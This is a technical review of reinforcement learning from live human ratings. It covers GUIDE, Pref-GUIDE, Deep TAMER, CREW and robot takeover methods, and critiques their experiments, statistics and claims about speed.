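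This is good evidence that the ratings are inconsistent, but weaker evidence that standards drift. The three images in a sample cover only about a second and a half, so a rater may have lowered a rating for something the agent did earlier, such as circling the same block. A wrong delay or stray mouse movement would also give similar samples different ratings. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, participants often gave different ratings to clips in which the agent had earned about the same task reward, and some differences may reflect real preferences that the task reward doesn't capture. To separate drift from the other explanations, researchers could check whether the later of two similar samples usually has the lower rating, since random noise would produce differences in both directions.

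### Pref-GUIDE Individual: comparing ratings within five seconds

Ji and Chen's remedy is to compare ratings that the person gave at nearly the same time. Suppose each rating is the sum of a fixed judgement *h* and a standard *b* that changes over time:

$$f_t = h(s_t,a_t) + b_t$$

The difference between two ratings *k* steps apart is then

$$f_t - f_{t+k} = h(s_t,a_t) - h(s_{t+k},a_{t+k}) + (b_t - b_{t+k})$$

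If *b* falls steadily by 0.8 over 1,200 samples, it changes by only 0.006 over nine steps. The last bracket is so small that the ratings differ almost entirely because the judgements differ. In the example above, exploring scores about 0.5 higher than standing still, both early and late.

Pref-GUIDE Individual turns one participant's ratings into comparisons as follows:

1. It takes a window of ten consecutive samples, which covers about five seconds.
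2. It forms all 45 possible pairs of samples in the window.
3. If the two ratings in a pair differ by less than 5% of the scale, it labels the pair a tie, with *y* = 0.5. On GUIDE's scale from −1 to 1, that means a difference below 0.1.
4. Otherwise, it sets *y* to 1 if the first sample has the higher rating and 0 if the second does.
5. It moves the window forward by one sample and repeats.

The system then trains a network *r* to score each sample. The predicted probability *P* that sample A beats sample B comes from the formula that Christiano and colleagues used for clips, known as the Bradley-Terry model, with the scores $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ in place of the sums. The loss for the pair is

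$$L = -\big[\,y\log P + (1-y)\log(1-P)\,\big]$$

Here is one window from an imaginary session in Find Treasure:

| Samples | What the agent does | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Searches a new corridor | 0.20, 0.20, 0.24 |
| 4–7 | Heads for the treasure, now in view | 0.55, 0.60, 0.62, 0.62 |
| 8–10 | Turns away from it | −0.30, −0.30, −0.35 |

Ratings within each group differ by less than 0.1, so pairs from the same group count as ties, giving 3 + 6 + 3 = 12 ties. The other 33 pairs have a winner. Heading for the treasure wins 12 pairs against searching and 12 against turning away, and searching wins 9 against turning away.

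An untrained network that gives every sample the same score predicts 50% for every pair. Its loss is 0.693 per pair, or 31.2 for the window. If training moves the scores to 1.5 for heading towards the treasure, 0 for searching and −1.5 for turning away, the total loss falls to 13.1. The ties account for 8.3 of that, and their loss can't go any lower.

A ten-minute maze session has 1,200 samples and therefore 1,191 windows, which produce 53,595 pairs. Most of these are repeats, because the windows overlap. The number of distinct pairs is the number of samples one step apart, plus the number two steps apart, and so on up to nine:

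$$1199 + 1198 + \cdots + 1191 = 10{,}755$$

If the training data keeps the repeats, a pair of neighbouring samples counts nine times and a pair nine steps apart counts once, so the samples that are hardest to tell apart get the most weight. The 10,755 comparisons contain no more information than the 1,200 ratings the system calculated them from, but they let the network use each rating in up to 18 comparisons.

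### What local comparisons lose

Comparing nearby ratings cancels only changes that affect all behaviours equally, including one kind that COACH's designers expected. In the earlier table of advantages, the ratings of all three actions fell by 10 as the agent improved, so the gaps between them stayed the same. But if a rater comes to dislike exploration while still tolerating a pause, early and late comparisons contradict each other, and the network again learns a compromise.

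The method also discards real differences that last longer than the window. Suppose a rater holds the mouse at −0.5 throughout one bad episode and at +0.5 throughout the next, better one. Every pair within either episode is a tie. Only windows that span the boundary reflect that the second episode was better, and those windows compare the end of one maze with the start of another. A longer window would capture more of these differences but cancel less of the drift.

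The comparison labels also omit the size of a preference. A rating of 0.62 gets a label of 1 whether it is compared with 0.24 or −0.35. The network can recover some of these differences, but only indirectly, from chains of comparisons.

The biggest practical problem is that the comparisons don't fix the zero point of the scores. Adding 0.5 to every score leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged, but in Find Treasure it would halve the time penalty. Adding 1.2 to scores that averaged zero would give the agent 0.2 points per step for circling. The overall scale isn't fixed either, because nothing in the formula keeps scores between −1 and 1. Ji and Chen don't report how they set the zero point or the scale before adding the scores to the task reward.

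Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) address part of this problem in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. They penalise their network for large rewards and for abrupt changes between steps, then normalise the learned reward and the task reward before adding them.

An earlier method avoids the zero-point problem altogether. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) used people's marks on good and bad moments to compare different times within an episode. Its agents handled objects and answered questions in a simulated world. The network gave each moment a score *U*, and the agent's reward was the change in that score:

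$$r_t = U(x_{t+1}) - U(x_t)$$

Adding a constant to every score doesn't change this reward. The reward also has the safe potential form described earlier, without discounting, so the agent gains nothing from a loop that returns it to the same score. In the published examples, the reward rose when the agent picked up the correct fruit and fell when it picked up the wrong one. Pref-GUIDE's scores could supply this kind of reward, but the network would then need to score how promising a situation is instead of how good a move was.

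### Pref-GUIDE Voting: 50 models judge each pair

Some of GUIDE's participants gave careful ratings, while others were erratic or barely engaged. Pref-GUIDE Voting tries to average out these differences using the 50 networks from Pref-GUIDE Individual, one per participant. For each pair of samples in a participant's recording, all 50 networks score both. Each network gives a full vote to the sample with the higher score, or half a vote to each if the scores are nearly equal. The share of votes for the first sample becomes the label *y*, and a new network learns from these labels with the same loss.

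For example, suppose sample A shows an agent entering an unexplored corridor and sample B shows it waiting near the start. If 34 networks score A higher, 6 score B higher and 10 find them about equal, the label is

$$y = \frac{34 + 10 \times 0.5}{50} = 0.78$$

The loss is lowest when the new network predicts a 78% chance that A wins, which means scoring A about 1.27 higher than B. For a pair with a 26 to 24 split, the label is 0.52, and the loss is lowest when A scores only 0.08 higher. A simple majority vote would label both pairs 1, as if everyone had agreed.

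The label measures the share of people who prefer A, not how strongly they prefer it. Fifty slight preferences for A give a label of 1, while 39 strong preferences for A and 11 slight ones for B give 0.78.

The votes also come from models of people, applied to footage that 49 of the 50 participants never saw. If each model were right about a pair 60% of the time, a majority of the 50 would be right about 90% of the time if their errors were independent, but only 60% of the time if they all made the same errors. The models probably share some errors, because they all learned from ratings that GUIDE had shifted by the same fixed delay, and untrained raters may share misconceptions.

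Pref-GUIDE gives every participant's model an equal vote. *Multi-trainer Interactive Reinforcement Learning System* (2022) instead weights each trainer's positive or negative feedback by an estimate of how trustworthy that trainer is. It can revise these estimates, correct earlier feedback and ask additional trainers. Weighting should help when a few raters are much worse than the rest, but it can also discount a minority who noticed something the others missed.

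### Results on GUIDE's recordings

Ji and Chen reused the recordings and saved agents from GUIDE's 50-person study instead of recruiting new participants. Each agent's networks and stored experience had been saved at the end of the human phase, so GUIDE and both versions of Pref-GUIDE could continue from the same agents. Differences between them should therefore come from the learned rater. The automated phase lasted 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 minutes in each maze task, five times as long as in the original maze experiments. Ji and Chen averaged each result over five random seeds.

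Pref-GUIDE reports results for all 50 participants and for the 15 with the highest scores on cognitive tests. For the top 15, Pref-GUIDE Individual beat GUIDE on all three tasks. With all 50, it scored slightly below GUIDE on Find Treasure. Local comparisons seem to help only when a participant's ratings already contain a clear signal.

Pref-GUIDE Voting did best for both groups. In Find Treasure and Hide-and-Seek, it also beat agents trained with the hand-written dense reward, which Zhang and colleagues had treated as an upper limit on what GUIDE could achieve. That reward was evidently not the best possible one. It encouraged agents to explore and get closer to the target, but the best route through a maze sometimes leads away from the target.

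Voting also took much more human time. Each agent's final learned rater drew on 50 participants, who together spent more than eight hours rating in each maze task, whereas GUIDE's learned rater used ten minutes of rating from one person. The extra time is reasonable if many agents will learn the same task, but voting doesn't help someone who has just trained one agent alone.

Ji and Chen tested parts of the method by removing or replacing them:

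| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Individual, with pairs from the whole session instead of five-second windows | Worse |
| Individual, without ties | Worse |
| Voting, with a simple majority instead of vote shares | Worse on all three tasks |
| One network trained on everyone's data, instead of Voting | Better on Bowling, worse on both maze tasks |

The first result supports the idea that distant ratings aren't comparable, which matters more than whether drift is the cause. The last result suggests that voting helps mainly when raters disagree. In Bowling, similar samples tended to have more consistent ratings, so a single network could benefit from the extra data with fewer contradictory ratings.

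Ji and Chen also counted how often each group of participants' models voted for the winning side:

| Participants, by cognitive score | Share of participants | Bowling | Find Treasure | Hide-and-Seek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 | 30% | 30.78% | 29.85% | 30.96% |
| Middle 20 | 40% | 39.22% | 40.38% | 40.08% |
| Bottom 15 | 30% | 30.00% | 29.77% | 28.96% |

They conclude that no group dominates the vote, but this is nearly guaranteed because every model has one vote per pair. A group's share can differ from its size only if its models vote with the winning side unusually often or rarely. The small size of those differences is more informative. Even in Hide-and-Seek, the top group's models voted with the winning side only about 7% more often than the bottom group's. Either the weaker raters' ratings give much the same ordering as everyone else's, or the networks agree for reasons unrelated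 to the ratings, such as a common response to images with more of the maze visible. Training networks on shuffled ratings would help distinguish these explanations. If those networks also agreed with one another, agreement would be weak evidence about human judgement.

Voting worked about equally well for the top 15 and for all 50. Ji and Chen attribute this to the vote filtering out noise, but they don't make clear whether 15 or 50 models voted in the top-15 condition. If all 50 voted in both conditions, similar results would be expected, because every agent was learning from almost the same collective judgement.

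Pref-GUIDE reports its results as learning curves, without a table of final scores or a significance test, so it is hard to say how large the gains are. The five seeds show how much training varies when the ratings stay the same, but not how well the method would work with a new group of people or with agents whose behaviour the participants had influenced through Pref-GUIDE from the start.

### The missing comparison

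None of these comparisons shows how much the agent gains from having a learned rater at all. For that, some agents would have to go through the human phase and then continue with only the task reward. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Ji and Chen describe such a group:

| Human phase | Automated phase | Reported? |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | Task reward only | Yes, as ordinary DDPG |
| Ratings + task reward | Learned rater + task reward | Yes, as GUIDE and Pref-GUIDE |
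| Ratings + task reward | Task reward only | No |
| Ratings + task reward | Constant rating + task reward | No |

Comparing the first two rows measures the combined effect of the person and the learned rater. If an agent already reaches the treasure regularly when the human phase ends, it may receive the +10 often enough to learn without dense feedback. The learned rater might then contribute little to its later progress.

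Pref-GUIDE's advantage over GUIDE shows that the choice of learned rater affects the result, but not that either one is better than none. GUIDE's learned rater could be holding its agents back by rewarding them according to outdated standards, and Pref-GUIDE's could be doing less harm. That seems unlikely for Voting, because it beat the hand-written reward, but the published comparisons don't rule it out.

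The missing test needs care, because suddenly removing the ratings could itself hurt the agents' performance. Suppose a participant's ratings averaged +0.4. With GUIDE's discount factor, 30 more steps of such ratings are worth about 10 points, as much as the treasure. When the ratings stop, the critic's estimates are far too high, and performance might drop while the critic adjusts. The experiment should therefore recalculate the rewards in the agent's stored experience without the ratings and continue long enough for the critic to recover.

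The last row of the table is a second check, which replaces the learned rater's predictions with a constant equal to their average. This would keep the total reward at about the same level but remove all information about which steps were good. If the learned rater beat both the constant and the task reward alone, the gain would have to come from its judgements of individual steps.

Other researchers may already have what they need to run this test. *Pref-GUIDE Dataset* (Ji, 2025) includes a 31.2-gigabyte file whose name suggests it contains the saved agents. Training the top 15 participants' agents for another 50 minutes in both mazes, with five seeds each, would take about 125 hours per row of the table. Ji and Chen say a single desktop computer with one graphics card can run their experiments.

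In related experiments from 2010, Knox and Stone had a person train the agents first. These agents did better than agents that learned from the task reward alone.

Nayak and colleagues provide a more recent example, though with comparisons of recorded runs instead of live ratings. Their simulated robot had to drive to a goal without hitting obstacles. With the task reward alone, it succeeded in 67.5% of runs. Adding a frozen reward model, trained on 350 human comparisons, raised this to 77.5%. The size of the benefit depended heavily on how they trained the reward model and how much weight they gave it:

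| Training of the reward model | Success at weight 0.1 | Success at weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| Comparisons and people's stated reasons | 73.3% | 68.3% |
| Comparisons, with a penalty for large or abruptly changing rewards | 75.0% | 81.7% |
| All of these | 78.3% | 73.3% |

The reward model trained only on comparisons did not improve on the task reward. (The 77.5% figure is for a weight of 0.2 but matches none of the rates in that column, so it presumably comes from separate runs.) The task reward in this experiment was already dense, so a learned reward had less to add than in Find Treasure. Even so, a model of human judgement can be good enough to train on and still add nothing, which can only be detected by comparison with a group trained without it.

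## What studies with human raters show about speed

Faster training can mean that the agent needs less clock time, fewer steps of experience, or less of a person's time. A method can improve one of these and worsen another. Ordinary reinforcement learning, for example, uses no rating time, so no method with a rater can beat it on that measure. The studies of Deep TAMER and GUIDE mostly report clock time.

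### Nine people who taught an agent to bowl

Warnell and colleagues asked nine people to train Deep TAMER agents on the Atari game Bowling. Each person first played two games, which gave the researchers a score to compare with the agent's. The person then practised rating for 10 minutes and could ask questions. The experimenters then reset the agent, and the person trained it for 15 minutes. Nine trainers followed the same procedure with the original TAMER.

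On average, the Deep TAMER agents passed their trainers' average score after 7 minutes and an expert player's score after 15. By the end, all nine agents had at least matched their own trainers, and six had beaten them. The original TAMER agents learned nothing useful, and neither did two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, Double DQN and A3C, in the same 15 minutes. In earlier work, several such algorithms had scored only 35 to 70 of a possible 270 points even after days of training.

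At about 20 steps a second, 15 minutes of Bowling is 18,000 steps. The standard algorithms had failed after 50 to 100 million steps, several thousand times as many. This is strong evidence that ratings can enable an agent to learn a task when it learns almost nothing from the game's own score.

The comparison with the trainers themselves is weaker. Two games are a short test for people who may never have played before, and each trainer's score could easily have been unusually low or high. The 15 minutes also leave out the practice session and the encoder's pretraining, and Double DQN and A3C had neither. A pretrained encoder probably wouldn't have made them competitive, though, given how badly they did with far more experience.

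### GUIDE's 50 raters

Zhang and colleagues recruited 50 adults, paid them $20 a session and told them only to assess how well the agents were doing. The tasks were Bowling, Find Treasure and Hide-and-Seek, which uses the same rewards as Find Treasure. After 10 minutes of rating, each agent trained for another 10 with the learned rater. The researchers compared GUIDE with four alternatives:

| Method | Task reward | Other feedback |
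|---|---|---|
| DDPG | Yes | None |
| SAC (soft actor-critic), a similar algorithm | Yes | None |
| Deep TAMER, adapted to continuous actions | No | A person's button presses |
| DDPG with the hand-written dense reward (mazes only) | Yes | Computed by a program |
| GUIDE | Yes | A person's mouse ratings, then the learned rater |

In the two maze tasks, the researchers saved each agent every two minutes and tested it on 100 episodes under conditions not used in training. If an agent's true success rate is 50%, a test of 100 episodes has a standard error of 5 percentage points, which is small enough to track a single agent's progress. Bowling agents played only one game of ten rolls per test, so their individual scores are much noisier.

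GUIDE did best in the mazes among the methods without a hand-written reward. Its success rate was up to 30 percent higher than DDPG's and up to 50 percent higher than Deep TAMER's, and it reached the level of the ordinary algorithms in half the training time. A larger share of the 50 raters could bring an agent to any given success rate with GUIDE than with Deep TAMER, so the improvement wasn't limited to a few gifted raters.

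In Bowling, all the methods performed about equally, with GUIDE slightly ahead of DDPG. This doesn't contradict the Deep TAMER result, because the two games are very different. In the Atari version, the agent presses a button at every frame and has to find the right moment to release and spin the ball. In GUIDE's version, it picks a starting position, a distance at which to start steering and a direction. The number of fallen pins already measures how good those choices were, so a rater who watches the same pins can add little.

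Zhang and colleagues also measured how much of the Find Treasure maze an agent had uncovered at each step of an episode. After two minutes of rating, GUIDE agents uncovered the maze faster than DDPG agents. Both kept improving, and later in training they explored at about the same rate. Ratings therefore seem to teach exploration early, and DDPG learns it without ratings a few minutes later. If GUIDE still finds the treasure more often after that, its agents must have learned something else, such as heading straight for the treasure once it comes into view. This measure is flawed because an agent that finds the treasure quickly has no reason to uncover the rest of the maze.

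### What the 30 percent means

Zhang and colleagues' wording leaves unclear whether GUIDE's 30 percent gain over DDPG is relative or in percentage points. If DDPG succeeds in 50% of episodes, a relative gain would bring GUIDE to 65%, and a gain in points would bring it to 80%. They plot their results as curves without a table of success rates. They put GUIDE's lead over Deep TAMER at up to "50 percent" in one sentence and at up to "40 points" for all 50 raters in another. These figures fit together best if both are in points and the larger one describes only the 15 raters with the highest scores on cognitive tests. In that case, the 30 percent is probably also in points, and may also describe only those 15.

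Either way, "up to" refers to the largest gap, so the typical gap must be smaller.

In the GUIDE paper, the 30% improvement in success rate is over DDPG, which uses no human guidance. Duke Pratt School of Engineering's announcement, *Training AI through Human Interactions Instead of Datasets* (2024), instead describes it as an improvement of up to 30% over the best existing methods that use human guidance. The only other method in the paper that uses a human rater is Deep TAMER, and GUIDE's lead over it is larger.

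The announcement also calls the experiment by far the largest of its kind, which is fair only for agents that learn from images. GUIDE had 50 raters and Deep TAMER had nine, but 107 people trained agents live in Knox and Stone's grid experiment ten years earlier.

The length of the Bowling sessions is uncertain too. The GUIDE paper gives 10 minutes of rating for every task, while Ji and Chen, who reused the recordings, give 5 minutes for Bowling. Five is more likely, because an earlier experiment by the same group allowed 5 minutes for Bowling and 10 for each maze, and GUIDE ran its Bowling tests twice as often as its maze tests, which would fit sessions half as long. Shorter sessions may be another reason the ratings helped so little in Bowling.

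### CREW and the Deep TAMER comparison

That earlier experiment was the first large test of CREW, the platform that GUIDE runs on. CREW is open-source software built with the Unity game engine. A participant can join a game as a player who controls a character or as a viewer who gives feedback. Viewers can rate the agent with buttons or a hovering mouse, or take control of it. The software generates new mazes and records the game and the participant's voice, gaze, pupils, heartbeat and brain activity. It also runs many sessions in parallel, which let Zhang, Ji and Chen test 50 people within a week.

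In sessions of about 40 minutes, participants took ten minutes of cognitive tests, then watched an instruction video for each of three tasks and trained Deep TAMER agents on all of them. Agents trained by the 15 participants with the highest test scores beat ordinary reinforcement learning by an average of 10 points in Bowling, learned faster in Find Treasure and did about equally well in Hide-and-Seek.

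These results are hard to reconcile with GUIDE's. A 30-point lead for GUIDE over DDPG and a 50-point lead over Deep TAMER would put Deep TAMER 20 points behind DDPG, if both gaps come from the same task and the same moment. In the CREW experiment, Deep TAMER was never clearly behind.

The most likely explanation is the length of training. The CREW experiment ended when the rating ended, while GUIDE's comparison ran for another ten minutes. During that time, DDPG still received +10 for every treasure. Deep TAMER had no task reward and no new ratings, so it could only keep training on the old ones. Some of GUIDE's lead over Deep TAMER may therefore come from having a task reward after the person left, rather than from using ratings better. A fairer comparison would give both methods the task reward and test them after exactly ten minutes.

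Deep TAMER may have led in Bowling because its networks made more updates, an average of 1,358 compared with 600 for DDPG and SAC. But the number of updates can't fully explain Deep TAMER's advantage across tasks, which was largest in Find Treasure, where it made slightly fewer updates than DDPG and SAC (1,115 compared with 1,200).

It also isn't clear whether the two experiments had the same 50 participants. The GUIDE paper compares one person's button and mouse ratings on the same task, so at least one person used both devices. If everyone did, and used the buttons first, the raters had more practice by the time they used GUIDE.

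In *CREW-WILDFIRE*, Hyun, Waytowich and Chen later used CREW to build a benchmark in which teams of language-model agents fight simulated wildfires.

### Missing controls

GUIDE's agents did better with ratings than without, but this doesn't prove that they learned from the raters' judgement. Any stream of numbers added to the reward changes how an agent learns. Random variation in the numbers can stop it from repeating the same poor behaviour, and a rater who tends to give high ratings offsets part of Find Treasure's time penalty whatever the agent does.

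Zhang and colleagues describe no control group with random ratings or with another person's. Both would be easy to add using the existing recordings:

- **Shuffled ratings.** The agent receives one rater's numbers in random order. Their average and spread stay the same, but they no longer depend on what the agent does.
- **Swapped ratings.** The agent receives, in the original order, the ratings that someone gave while watching a different agent. This also preserves the long stretches in which a rater hardly moves the mouse, and any drift from generous to strict.

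The raters' judgement would explain GUIDE's advantage over DDPG if agents trained in these ways did no better than DDPG, but not if they did nearly as well as GUIDE's agents.

A third control would be a simple exploration bonus. The clearest early effect of the ratings was faster exploration, so a program that rewards the agent for each newly uncovered part of the maze might provide much of the same benefit. The program would need only the picture on the screen. The hand-written dense reward includes such a bonus, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test the bonus on its own.

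### Counting people and random seeds

Training results vary even without a rater, because networks start from random values and agents explore at random. A seed is the number that fixes this randomness, and researchers repeat a run with several seeds to measure how much results vary by chance. GUIDE's raters each trained one agent per task, so differences among the 50 runs reflect both the raters and chance. Zhang and colleagues mention "multiple random seeds" for DDPG, and their exploration results compare only five DDPG seeds with the agents trained by the 15 raters who had the highest test scores.

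The small number of DDPG runs limits how precisely anyone can measure the gain. Suppose success rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 15 points. The average of 50 GUIDE runs then has a standard error of 15/√50 = 2.1 points, and the average of five DDPG runs has one of 15/√5 = 6.7. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{2.1^2 + 6.7^2} \approx 7.0$$

A lead of 30 points would still be convincing, but a lead of 10 could easily be luck. Running DDPG with 50 seeds as well would reduce the standard error to 3.0. Those extra runs need no participants and would take about 15 hours on one computer, at 20 minutes each.

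Selecting the top 15 raters also favors GUIDE in the comparison, because DDPG has no equivalent of a talented rater. The researchers rightly selected them by test scores rather than by how well their agents did, but the result still shows what GUIDE can do with selected people. The result for all 50 raters is more useful to someone who plans to use whoever is available, and GUIDE beat DDPG by a large margin there too.

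Pref-GUIDE can't settle these questions because it started from the same recordings and saved agents. A replication would need new raters, and preferably researchers who didn't help design the system.

### What ten minutes of rating saves

In the mazes, an agent makes about two decisions a second. If GUIDE reaches in 10 minutes the level that DDPG reaches in 20, the three measures of speed come out as follows. The table also includes Deep TAMER and the full training run of Pref-GUIDE Voting, which pools the ratings of all 50 participants:

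| Result | Minutes on the clock | Agent's steps | Minutes of human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep TAMER passes its trainers' average in Atari Bowling | 7 | 8,400 | 17, including practice |
| DDPG reaches its 20-minute level in a maze | 20 | 2,400 | 0 |
| GUIDE reaches the same level | 10 | 1,200 | 10 |
| Pref-GUIDE Voting completes a maze run | 60 | 7,200 | 500, shared by all the agents |

GUIDE's rater thus spends ten minutes to save ten minutes of computer time. That may be worthwhile for a physical robot, since each step takes real time and wears the machine, but it isn't in a simulator, where computer time is cheap.

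GUIDE's time saving may disappear in a simulator that can run faster than real time. Its human phase has to run at a speed that a person can follow, and in these experiments DDPG ran at that speed too. If the simulator could run four times as fast without a rater, DDPG would complete its 20 minutes of experience in 5 minutes and finish before GUIDE. The number of steps is therefore the best measure of what ratings contribute to learning. By that measure, GUIDE's advantage in the mazes is about a factor of two, compared with a factor of thousands for Deep TAMER in Atari Bowling. The difference probably reflects how hard each task is without a rater more than the quality of the two methods.

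A human rater is more useful if their feedback improves the agent's final performance instead of only speeding up learning. GUIDE's 20 minutes of training are too short to show whether final performance improves.

### Which people train better agents

Before rating any agents, GUIDE's participants took six cognitive tests, with six trials in each:

| Test | What the participant does |
|---|---|
| Eye alignment | Lines up a ball on one side of the screen with a target on the other |
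| Reflex | Clicks as soon as the screen turns from yellow to green |
| Theory of behaviour | Watches a ball move in a fixed pattern, then predicts where it will be one second after a pause |
| Mental rotation | Finds which of three shapes can't be rotated to match a target |
| Mental fitting | Finds which of three pieces fits together with a target |
| Spatial mapping | Watches an agent with a limited view move through a maze, then picks out the maze from three |

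The 15 people with the highest overall scores trained better agents than the group as a whole. Mental rotation and mental fitting best predicted overall success, and people with fast reflexes did better in Hide-and-Seek. Zhang and colleagues suggest that quick reactions helped because the game changes fast, so a late rating applies to the wrong moment.

They report an overall Pearson correlation of 7.522 (p = 0.001) between test scores and agents' performance, which is impossible because a correlation must lie between −1 and 1. The printed number may be the slope of a fitted line, which can take any value. A misplaced decimal point doesn't explain it, because with 50 people a p-value of 0.001 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45, and a correlation of 0.7522 would have a far smaller p-value.

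A correlation of 0.45 would mean that test scores account for about 20% of the variation in how well the agents did. The rater's ability could matter more than that, because luck in training weakens the correlation. If random seeds caused half the variation between agents, even a perfect measure of skill could correlate with the results at no more than √0.5, or about 0.71. A study would need each person to train several agents to separate skill from luck.

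The links between single tests and single tasks are less reliable. Comparing six tests and an overall score with three tasks and a total gives 28 correlations, and one or two would be expected to pass the usual 5% threshold even if none were real. The CREW experiment found similar patterns, including the link between reflexes and Hide-and-Seek, but this is independent support only if its participants were different people. Zhang, Ji and Chen themselves declined to draw a general conclusion from it.

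Duke's Pratt School of Engineering went further and announced that spatial reasoning and rapid decision-making "significantly influenced" how well people guided the agents, but the experiment can't show that. People who were tired or didn't care would have done badly at both the tests and the rating, and experience with video games could improve both. Nobody has shown that training people's spatial skills makes them better raters.

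The reflex result may also depend on GUIDE's design. In the mazes, GUIDE uses the same one-second delay for everyone, which puts people whose timing differs at a disadvantage. If the system measured each person's delay, slower people might do just as well.

### One person guiding a team of robots

CREW also lets people take over from the agents. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Multi-Robot Collaboration from Single-Human Guidance*, used this feature in a team version of Hide-and-Seek. The hiders move at 8 metres per second and the seekers at 5, so the seekers have to work together to cut them off. A scripted team in which each seeker chased the nearest hider won 36.4% of games with three players on each side.

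One expert watched the seekers, chose one whenever help was needed and clicked where it should go. The other seekers carried on by themselves. The expert provided 40 minutes of guidance, and the agents learned by copying it. The best team then won 84.2% of three-against-three games.

Most of the improvement may have come from sources other than the expert's guidance. The networks had already learned from 8,000 games of scripted play before the expert guided them. In games with four players on each side, the script won 48.7%. A network that learned from the scripted games to predict positions several steps ahead won 81.3% without human guidance. The full method won 94.2%, but it also used a different network, which had learned to predict its teammates' actions. When the researchers trained the simpler network on the expert's guidance, it won 80.7%, so the guidance did not improve that network's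 results.

Ji and colleagues also varied the amount of guidance, in teams of one scripted seeker and one trained one. They report that 10, 20 and 40 minutes raised the success rate by 22.1%, 28.2% and 42.6% against one hider, and by 29.2%, 46.7% and 59.8% against two. These gains must be relative, because the final success rate against two hiders was only 56.44%, and subtracting 59.8 points would put the starting rate below zero. (Three of the four authors also worked on GUIDE, which is a reason to doubt that GUIDE's 30 percent is in points.) Working back from the final rates gives:

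| Expert guidance | Success against one hider | Success against two hiders |
|---|---|---|
| None (simpler network) | 55% | 35% |
| 10 minutes | 67% | 46% |
| 20 minutes | 71% | 52% |
| 40 minutes | 79% | 56% |

The first step includes the change of network, so the later rows show the effect of the expert's time more clearly. The 30 minutes of expert time between the second row and the last added about 11 points in each case.

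The researchers repeated the experiment with small wheeled robots and 45 minutes of new guidance. With three robots on each side, the best team won 16 of 20 games and the scripted team won 11 of 20. The difference is in the same direction as in the simulation, but a gap of that size in 20 games could be due to chance.

### What the same minutes buy with takeovers

Liu and colleagues made a closer comparison between training with and without a person, using robot arms. They measured how long HIL-SERL, in which an operator corrects the robot during training, took to succeed in 50 out of 50 attempts. They also tested SERL, which gets no corrections. Both started with 20 demonstrations, and people judged whether each attempt had succeeded.

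| Task | Without takeovers (SERL) | With takeovers (HIL-SERL) |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting a USB plug | 20 of 50 after 8 minutes | 50 of 50 after 6 minutes |
| Inserting a power plug | 0 of 50 after 8 minutes | 50 of 50 after 8 minutes |
| Opening a drawer | 0 of 50 after 45 minutes | 50 of 50 after 45 minutes |
| Hanging up a hanger | 0 of 50 after 33 minutes | 50 of 50 after 48 minutes |
| Hanging up a correction tape | 6 of 50 after 25 minutes | 50 of 50 after 60 minutes |
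| Hanging up a spoon | 0 of 50 after 35 minutes | 50 of 50 after 70 minutes |

In the first three tasks, HIL-SERL trained no longer than SERL, so the difference fairly measures what the takeovers added. In the other three, HIL-SERL trained longer, and SERL might have narrowed the gap with more training.

Eight minutes of takeovers by a human operator raised a robot's success at inserting a plug from 0% to 100%, while ten minutes of ratings in GUIDE raised success by at most 30 percentage points. But the robot started every attempt from the same position and had 20 demonstrations to learn from, whereas GUIDE's agents had no demonstrations and faced new mazes in every test. The operator also had to be able to control a robot arm.

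Counting the minutes of human work fairly is also difficult. HIL-SERL's operator has to watch the whole session, even if they rarely step in, and the demonstrations take extra time. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *EvoHIL*, describe similar systems in which operators demonstrate the task, correct the robot and confirm when it has succeeded. GUIDE's raters, by contrast, only had to move a mouse.

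CREW would allow a direct test, since it offers ratings and takeovers in the same mazes. Researchers could randomly assign new participants to ten minutes of one or the other, train all the agents with DDPG, and test them when the person leaves and again an hour later. Takeovers would probably win in Find Treasure. Ten minutes is enough for at least 40 episodes, and a person at the controls could lead the agent to the treasure in many of them, so the agent would receive the +10 reward from the start. With ratings, the agent doesn't receive it until it finds the treasure by itself. The result would be harder to predict in a task that people can judge but can't perform.

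## How learned and scripted raters mislead

Researchers use "simulated feedback" to mean both learned raters, such as GUIDE's, and the scripted raters that replace people in experiments. A bad learned rater harms the agents it trains. Researchers who compare methods using a bad scripted rater may pick the wrong method and not find out until they try it with people.

### Contradictory ratings and flat predictions

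Because squared error pulls a network towards the average of conflicting ratings, its predictions vary less than the ratings did. If *f* is the rating and *x* is what the network sees, the variance of the ratings splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(f) = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[f \mid x]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(f \mid x)\big]$$

The first term in the sum is the variance of the best possible predictions. The second is the disagreement among ratings of the same input, which no network can predict. If the first term is a quarter of the total variance, the best predictions have half the standard deviation of the ratings.

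Ji and Chen paired near-identical samples from one participant, eight pairs per task, and the two samples in a pair often had very different ratings. In the mazes, paired samples were at least 50 seconds apart, so they came from different episodes. Ji and Chen matched the samples using a two-dimensional map, which can place dissimilar samples side by side, but the printed pairs do look alike.

Such pairs could show how well any learned rater can do. Half the average squared difference between the two ratings estimates the unpredictable part of the variance. If the root-mean-square difference is 0.6, that part is 0.18, and if the total variance is 0.25, no network that sees only these images can explain more than 28% of it. A network with a mean squared error close to 0.18 would then be limited by unpredictable variation in the ratings, and making it larger wouldn't help.

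The few learned ratings that Zhang and colleagues reported from GUIDE look flat in this way. They span about half the range of the reported human ratings, although the two sets come from different runs. In the two runs that the network scored, the hand-written dense reward varied by 2.68 and 4.08 points, while the learned ratings varied by 0.14 and 0.11.

When the predictions cover a narrower range than the person's ratings, it is better to make the ratings easier to predict, by correcting the delay, comparing only nearby ratings or pooling several raters, than to multiply the predictions. Multiplying them also multiplies their errors, and in Find Treasure it can cancel the time penalty.

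### Praise the person would no longer give

The virtual-dog experiment suggested that people judge an action partly against what the agent usually does. Their standard rises as the agent improves, but a learned rater's standard stays fixed once the person stops giving ratings.

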